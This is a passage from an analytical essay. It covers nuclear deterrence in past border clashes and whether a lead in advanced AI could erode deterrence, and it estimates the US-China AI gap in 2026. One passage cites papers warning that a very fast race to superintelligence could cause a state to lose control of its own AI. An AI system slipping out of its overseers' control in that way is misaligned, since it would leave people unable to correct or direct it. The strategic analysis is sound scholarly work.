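The Ussuri clashes are the best evidence that conventional parity can restrain a state even when fear of nuclear weapons contributes little, since Moscow seems to have feared China's army much more than its few warheads. Parity mattered less on 10 May 2025, when India stopped its strikes even though Pakistan's strikes were achieving almost nothing. But Pakistan still had a large army close to the border that could have met an invasion.

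Kargil is the best test of whether outside pressure caused the restraint, because Vajpayee ordered Indian forces to stay behind the Line of Control before other governments had done much to help India. Bailo and Goldsmith compare two scholars who disagree about whether he was hoping for that help. S. Paul Kapur quotes Ved Malik, then India's army chief, who said that political leaders held back to win international support. Sumit Ganguly replies that world opinion cannot have restrained a government that had few qualms about using force and faced an election and an angry public. He concludes that Pakistan's nuclear weapons must have been the main reason for the restraint, but admits that no public statement proves it.

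Bailo and Goldsmith think the evidence is not enough to choose between Malik's and Ganguly's explanations. Malik was close to the decision, but generals and ministers have reasons to credit diplomacy rather than fear. Ganguly's argument by elimination works only if it rules out every other explanation, and it overlooks the fear of a long conventional war, a prospect that had worried India's air force chief. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, also finds nuclear deterrence the most convincing explanation for the absence of full-scale war in 1999, but the same objection applies. Researchers also disagree about how nuclear weapons affected Pakistan. Panda and Narang argue that the weapons emboldened it for a time, while War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* denies this.

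Outside pressure and nuclear fear are almost impossible to separate as causes of the restraint in May 2025, because the United States stepped in partly out of fear that the fighting might turn nuclear. Without nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan would probably have had more time to fight before another country intervened.

Trade with Pakistan cannot have restrained India much in May 2025, because there had never been much of it and Pakistan had suspended it in 2019. But war has other economic costs, and fear of nuclear war causes some of them. In mid-2002, with the two armies facing each other, the United States and several other governments urged their citizens to leave India because they thought a war might go nuclear. The warnings frightened foreign businesses before any fighting had started.

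Nuclear weapons seem to explain India's restraint towards Pakistan much better than they explain Soviet or Chinese restraint. India has repeatedly had a motive to send its army across the border, the terrain is suitable, and it has done so before. Pakistan's warheads are the most obvious new obstacle, though its ability to mobilize quickly also matters. Small stakes and the prospect of a hard conventional fight would probably have been enough to restrain the Soviet Union in 1969 and China in 2020.

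### Park's argument about 2025

Junyong Park, a South Korean army officer and researcher, argues in *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling* (2026) that nuclear weapons kept the wars of 2025 limited but also helped to cause them. Park compares the fighting between India and Pakistan with Israel's war against Iran and Russia's war in Ukraine, and concludes that leaders in all three cases trusted nuclear deterrence to prevent a total war. In Park's account, leaders thought this upper limit, or "strategic ceiling", was firm, so they felt safe using conventional force to gain status and regional power, which lowered the threshold for starting a war.

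Leaders who believe in such a firm limit have much less reason to stop early than the attacker in the earlier calculation, whose risk rose with each increase in force.

Only one of the three wars was between nuclear-armed states. Park includes the other two because of the role of outside powers, arguing that the United States and Russia avoid fighting each other, which leaves room for wars involving their partners. This avoidance may help explain why NATO has not sent troops to Ukraine, but it does not show how far a state can press an opponent that has its own nuclear weapons. Russia's full-scale invasion began in 2022, so it is also poor evidence that the threshold fell in 2025.

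Timing is also a problem in the India–Pakistan case. India began to strike openly across the Line of Control only in 2016, 18 years after both countries' nuclear tests, and an unchanged nuclear balance cannot explain the change. Park also mentions precision weapons, which let leaders think they can choose exactly how much pain to inflict. Those weapons and the policies of Modi's government together explain the timing better.

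If nuclear stability had made conventional war generally more attractive, it should have done so on India's border with China too. China and India both had larger arsenals in 2025 than during the Galwan clash, yet they were easing tensions along the border.

Park offers little evidence of what leaders were thinking. The article's notes cite nothing published after 2022, so its statements that India and Pakistan felt certain the war would not go nuclear rest on general theories written before the fighting. Park also argues that both governments accepted mediation out of "nuclear anxiety", but leaders who felt that certain would have had little to be anxious about. Park could reply that they were confident on 7 May and frightened by 10 May, which is plausible given what happened in between, but that would mean the limit on escalation was much less firm than they had thought.

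Part of the argument that nuclear weapons caused the restraint still holds. India was more willing to strike Pakistan in 2025 than it had been in 2008, but the fighting stayed far below nuclear use. Grare (2025), in *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, agrees that the nuclear danger still constrained the fighting, although the limits were no longer geographic. In Grare's view, India behaved more cautiously than it admitted. India acted like a government that believed there was a limit and did not want to find out where it was. Its caution cannot show that the limit would have held if India had pushed harder.

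### Clashes that leaders expected to stay small

Leaders usually choose whether to start a fight, and they are more likely to start one if they think it will stay small. The recorded clashes are therefore a biased sample. Suppose nuclear-armed states have ten disputes, and a clash would carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war in five of them and a one-in-ten chance in the other five. If leaders can tell which disputes are safer, they will fight only over those five. Someone who studied those fights would put the risk at 0.1 percent, although the average for all ten disputes is about 5 percent.

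This bias also hides what may be the largest effect of nuclear weapons. If they prevented a Soviet attack on Western Europe, that success does not appear in any list of clashes. The fights that did break out are the ones the weapons failed to prevent, so they are a poor source of evidence for deterrence. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser (2024) argue similarly that most research on nuclear threats neglects the fact that states choose when to make them. Beardsley and Asal tried to correct for two such selection effects and still found more restraint against nuclear-armed opponents, which is a reason to give their result more weight than a simple count.

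The bias depends on how well leaders judge the danger, and they often judge it badly. Mao seems not to have considered the nuclear balance before the ambush on Zhenbao, and Pakistan's generals expected the fighting at Kargil to last a few days. A fight that leaders thought was safe can still be violent. In Schram's model, the danger of nuclear war can make conventional wars rarer but more aggressive, because a state that decides to fight wants to finish quickly. The next clash may therefore not resemble the last four.

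Drawing one lesson from these cases is also risky because they differ so much. A fist fight under a no-guns agreement may have very little in common with a missile strike near a nuclear headquarters. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that scholars tend to treat such crises as having a single logic, though they disagree about what it is.

A separate problem is that none of the four clashes threatened a state's survival. No government was close to losing its capital, its army or its hold on power, so none had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons to save itself.

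The nearest comparison is Pakistan in 1971, when it had no nuclear weapons and lost the territory where more than half its people lived in a two-week war with India. In January 1972 its new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, gathered the country's scientists and told them to build a bomb. Pakistan built it to prevent another defeat of that kind, and India has not tried to inflict one since.

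## What an AGI lead could add below the nuclear threshold

On the last night of the May 2025 fighting, India damaged Pakistani air bases with missiles better than Pakistan's own. An AGI lead, meaning a period in which one state has AGI (or much better AGI) and its rival does not, might give the leading state that kind of advantage in many weapons at once. Writers on AI disagree about whether the rival's nuclear weapons would still hold the leading state back.

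Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks they would not. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expects AGI to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would then make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

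If AI fit ten years of progress into one, a state could build a Gulf War-sized advantage with an AI lead of only two or three years. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war shows only what a technological lead can do to an army. For nuclear forces, Aschenbrenner predicts that better sensors would find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. None of this exists yet, and he admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress.

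The best-known reply is *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein (not the Goldstein who studied the Ussuri clashes) and the law professor Salib. They argue that if nuclear retaliation is still possible, the loser of the AGI race will have much less power abroad but will still be able to defend its own territory.

Goldstein and Salib think arsenals might be hard to disable partly because the weapons are so simple. The first atomic bombs contained no computers, and long-range missiles can work with 1950s technology. The United States divides its weapons among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, and does not connect them to a network that an outsider could easily hack. Better sensors would help find submarines, but physics limits how much engine noise gets through churning seawater. Goldstein and Salib are less sure about the systems that transmit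 launch orders, which hackers might be able to reach.

A state that saw its arsenal becoming vulnerable could also protect it. It could let more people order a launch, so that killing the president would not prevent a launch. It could build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps telling it not to. It could threaten to wreck the climate by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which no missile defence could prevent. All these measures would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

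Nobody can test either view yet, but the conditions for Aschenbrenner's are harder to meet. The leader has to destroy or block nearly all of its rival's weapons, because the rival needs only a few to survive. If the leader has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and those chances are independent, it has only about a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten. The odds would be much better if one new sensor revealed every submarine at once, which is the kind of breakthrough Aschenbrenner has in mind.

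### Would the lead be large enough?

Even if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear arsenal, a state might never get far enough ahead of its rivals to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, yet have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. They also think military strength may depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast AI could produce them.

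A rival also has ways to close the gap. It can train its own model on the leader's outputs (distillation) or steal the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, but keeping out the best-equipped governments would take level 5. A stolen model is less useful to a state without the chips to run many copies. As a last resort, the rival could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider any of these points conclusive, and they expect AI to improve cybersecurity as well as attacks.

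In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if two conditions held. Military capability would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement, and the new capability would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. They assume that both conditions hold and argue that this would make a race extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. It might use conventional missiles or cyberattacks in the hope of avoiding a nuclear reply.

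With such a missile strike, the weaker state would start a direct clash, as China did in 1969 and Pakistan did in 1999. An AGI lead could therefore provoke a clash before it made the leader much stronger.

A slow approach to superintelligence would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. A very fast one might not, but both papers point out that it would increase the danger of the leading state losing control of its own AI. A state that lost control of its AI would have no military advantage to use.

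### What each advantage would change

An AGI lead could change the stronger side's chance of winning at a given level of force, the risk that the loser uses nuclear weapons, or the damage those weapons could do. Which of these it changes matters, because in the earlier calculation a better chance of winning did not by itself make the attacker use more force.

| Possible advantage | Chance of winning | Risk of nuclear use | Damage from retaliation | What exists and what is speculative |
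|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone forces | Much higher, especially if they can hold land | Higher if they take territory or fly near nuclear sites | Unchanged unless they can find and disable launchers | Ordinary drones exist in large numbers; robot armies and mouse-sized saboteurs are speculative |
| Cyber operations | Higher, mostly at the start of a war | Higher if they disrupt warning systems or communications | Lower only if they stop launch orders | Models can write attacks in tests; disabling an arsenal is speculative |
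| Missile defence | Somewhat higher, by protecting bases | Higher if the rival fears for its deterrent | Much lower if it is nearly perfect | It exists against limited attacks; a shield against hundreds of warheads is speculative |
| Faster planning | Higher | Could go either way | Little direct effect | Partly available; command by AI is speculative |
| Finding submarines and mobile launchers | Little direct effect | Much higher if the rival finds out | Much lower | Speculative for a whole arsenal |

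Many of India's drones in 2025 used radio links that were easy to jam. A drone that can navigate and choose targets by itself does not need a link, so better software would help even if the aircraft stayed the same. This is among the least speculative gains an AGI lead could bring.

Robots that could occupy land would matter much more, because India's missiles could not take territory. But these robots would help most in an invasion, where the risk of nuclear use is highest.

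**Cyber operations.** Goldstein and Salib may be right that hackers could not reach the warheads themselves, but they would have a better chance against radars, power grids and military communications. An attack that blinded a rival's radars to help a conventional air raid would look the same as the opening of a nuclear first strike. A large enough campaign could also strangle an economy or destabilize a government without an invasion, and Pakistan has named both among its conditions for nuclear use.

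Cyber weapons are also awkward for making threats. A state may not be believed unless it shows exactly what it can break, but showing this gives its opponent a chance to repair the weakness.

**Missile defence.** Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles and drones, 99 percent of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted. Many of those weapons were slow drones, and Israel had warning. Even a 99 percent interception rate would be poor protection against nuclear weapons, because if China could fire all of its roughly 620 warheads, about six would get through. The defender would need about a 99.9 percent chance of intercepting each warhead to have an even chance of stopping them all.

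Defence works better combined with a first strike. If the leader destroyed 90 percent of the 620 warheads before launch and intercepted 90 percent of the rest, about six would again get through, even though neither measure worked especially well. This helps Aschenbrenner's case, but six warheads on the largest cities could still kill millions of people, so stopping 99 percent of the warheads would prevent less than 99 percent of the damage.

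**Faster planning.** AI could choose targets, assign weapons and revise the plan after losses much faster than a human staff. If that shortened a war, it would leave less time for accidents, which is Schram's argument for overwhelming force, but also less time to stop the fighting. On 10 May 2025, the Indian and Pakistani operations chiefs did not speak until four hours after Pakistan first tried to use the hotline. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that shorter decision times would undermine hotlines, though they accept that AI advice might be more reliable than human advice.

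Even with better intelligence, the state leading in AGI could not learn its rival's nuclear threshold, because the rival's leaders do not know it themselves. AI might still help the leading state to locate the rival's missiles or to predict how particular generals would behave.

An AGI lead would probably raise the risk of a nuclear attack before it reduced the damage a rival could do. The risk can rise as soon as the rival believes that the leader's new weapons might destroy its arsenal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, citing earlier research, note that the mere impression of such a capability could undermine deterrence. The possible damage falls only if the weapons work, and nobody can rehearse a strike on another country's entire arsenal. A state with an AGI lead might therefore spend some time facing a frightened opponent whose missiles could still reach it.

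### How good a guide the four clashes are

The gaps in strength were fairly small in the four clashes, and no stronger side had an advantage close to the coalition's over Iraq in 1991.

The fights were also short, at least in 2020 and 2025. An advantage that destroys a few more aircraft each night matters little over four days but a great deal over six months. AI-run factories might also keep the cost of missiles from limiting a longer Indian campaign.

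More importantly, an AGI lead could remove some of the reasons for restraint. The Soviet Union worried about a hard conventional war in 1969, and China probably did in 2020, but a state with robot armies might not. If so, those two clashes understate how far it would press, and any restraint would depend more on fear of nuclear war. India's restraint towards Pakistan is a better guide in that respect, because nuclear weapons seem to explain more of it.

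An AGI lead may also achieve less than these clashes suggest, because their stakes were so small. A government that lost one could still hope to do better next time. If a government expected a rival's AGI to leave it permanently inferior, it might accept a much higher risk of nuclear war to prevent that.

China came closest to that position in October 1969, when it put its missile forces on full alert in response to threats that Moscow probably did not intend to carry out. An AGI leader could cause the same reaction simply by building weapons that might disarm its rival.

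An AGI lead would also be temporary, which gives both sides a reason to act early. The leader may want to use its advantage before it disappears, and the rival may want to act before that advantage grows. It is somewhat reassuring that nuclear powers have passed up similar chances before. In 1969 the Soviet Union could have attacked China's arsenal while it was still very small, but chose not to. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until 1949 and did not use its bombs to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

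The American nuclear monopoly is a weaker precedent than it looks. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States had only a few dozen bombs. It had the technology well before it had enough weapons to be sure of winning a war, and an AGI leader could face the same delay.

### Homelands and third countries

Goldstein and Salib expect nuclear weapons to protect a state's own territory much better than its position abroad. If the United States lost the AGI race, it could still threaten nuclear retaliation against an invader, but it could hardly make a believable nuclear threat over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They therefore predict more proxy wars, as the AGI leader picks fights in other countries, but not necessarily a much greater risk of all-out nuclear war.

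The direct clashes fit the basic distinction, since nuclear weapons did not protect Pakistan's soldiers at Kargil or win Zhenbao for Moscow. The prediction about proxy wars is less secure. Goldstein and Salib write that nuclear powers generally do not threaten nuclear use in such wars, and that the side with the stronger conventional forces can usually expect to win. But Russia has repeatedly threatened nuclear use over Ukraine, and the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan both failed against much weaker opponents. Better drones would not necessarily have given either of them a local government with popular support.

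A weaker nuclear state can also make a foreign country more dangerous to attack by sending its own soldiers there. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but killing those soldiers might have started a much larger war. An AGI leader would face a similar problem if it wanted to take a third country where the weaker state had troops. Its precision weapons might let it cut those troops off without killing many of them, which would leave the weaker state to decide whether to escalate.

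Some places don't fit either category. China regards Taiwan as part of its own territory, so it could more believably threaten nuclear war over Taiwan than over a distant ally. A US nuclear threat to protect Japan, its treaty ally, would be more believable than one to protect a reef in the South China Sea, but less believable than one to protect California.

The distinction may also weaken over time. A leader that took its rival's partners, bases and trade routes one by one would be salami-slicing on a much larger scale than China did in Ladakh. No single loss would justify nuclear war, but a state that had lost most of its foreign trade might conclude that the next loss threatened its survival, even though no foreign soldier had entered its territory.

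### How far ahead the leaders are in late 2026

The United States has the strongest AI models, and China is its closest competitor. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Estimates of the gap between the two countries vary a lot.

Chinese models were on average 10 to 15 percent behind US models over the year to mid-2026 but only 6 percent behind in June, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The gap was about 3 percent by October, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), though China Daily is a state newspaper. An American scholar quoted in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

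Such percentages can understate a gap. If one model scores 95 percent on a test and another scores 92, their scores differ by about 3 percent, but the weaker model makes 60 percent more mistakes. In a war, those mistakes could matter more than the average score.

Estimates in months are more useful for this question. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of a four-month lag for Chinese models that anyone can download. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be as long as nine months, citing limits on chip exports to China, the immaturity of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

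Tests of hacking ability showed a much wider gap. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, probably the most capable Chinese model at the time, according to an expert interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The British and American governments tested it within a week. It scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. One test measured whether a model could turn a known software weakness into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This is a single preliminary assessment, but it measures something closer to a military skill than most benchmarks do.

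Comparisons of public models also leave out unreleased ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a forecaster who points out that AI companies have models more powerful than any they have released. Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Adding a few months for unreleased American models gives a rough American lead of six months to a year.

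How much a lead of a few months is worth depends on how fast AI is improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. At that rate, a model four months ahead of its rival can handle tasks about twice as long, and a model nine months ahead can handle tasks nearly six times as long. If the doubling time halved, a nine-month lead would mean tasks 32 times as long. A rival that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in ability when progress speeds up.

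The trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

It is less clear that the trend applies to military work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they reviewed useful. It also reports that models improve faster on tasks where a computer can check the answer than on tasks where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Writing a cyberattack is the first kind of task, since the attack either gets in or does not. Designing a new weapon, or a campaign that an enemy will try to disrupt, is closer to the second. Naam's *The Most Important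 Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with internal figures from two AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI reported and 41 times what Google reported.

The lead could also grow if AI speeds up AI research and the leader benefits first. According to Mowshowitz, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI was improving at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

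In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the report's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. That would probably help the United States keep its lead, because its companies have more advanced chips.

Russia has about seven times as many usable warheads as China, so it would be much harder to disarm. It also has no AI company close to the leaders, so the American lead in AI is much larger over Russia than over China. But Russia can download Kimi K3, as can Pakistan or any other state with enough chips to run it. As long as Chinese companies keep publishing models this good, many nuclear-armed states can stay within about a year of the frontier in software, even if they lack the computing power to use it widely.

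### From better AI to better weapons

A lead of six months to a year is short compared with the time it takes to field major weapons. In 2001 the United States chose a company to build the F-35 fighter, and the first squadron was ready in 2015. After the 2025 fighting, India planned a national air-defence system for 2035. Smaller improvements are quicker. Pakistan tested a longer-range version of an existing missile 17 months after the ceasefire.

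Slow production delays the leader's advantage but doesn't shorten it, even when a new weapon takes longer to build than the lead lasts. If both sides need three years to build the weapon, and the rival learns how nine months after the leader, the rival will get it nine months after the leader does.

A rival that builds faster would shorten the lead. If the leader needs 36 months to build the weapons and the rival needs 27, a nine-month lead in AI disappears by the time the leader's weapons are ready. China might be such a rival. Aschenbrenner writes that if there is one thing China can do better than the United States, "it's building stuff". Spies could also save China months of design work, and the leader's long build time would let China disperse its missiles or build more. China has added about 50 warheads a year since 2020.

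Software avoids most of this delay. A state could use better AI for cyberattacks or planning within weeks, and could update drones it already owns. A lead of under a year would therefore help most with these uses, which mainly improve the chance of winning. Systems that could greatly reduce the damage from nuclear retaliation, such as a near-perfect missile defence or sensors across whole oceans, need factories, testing and years of deployment.

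A runaway acceleration in AI research could make this estimate much too low. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might then be decisive, perhaps through hacking alone. If hacking did not disable the rival's arsenal, the leader would still have to build the machines its AI had designed, while the rival already had its missiles.
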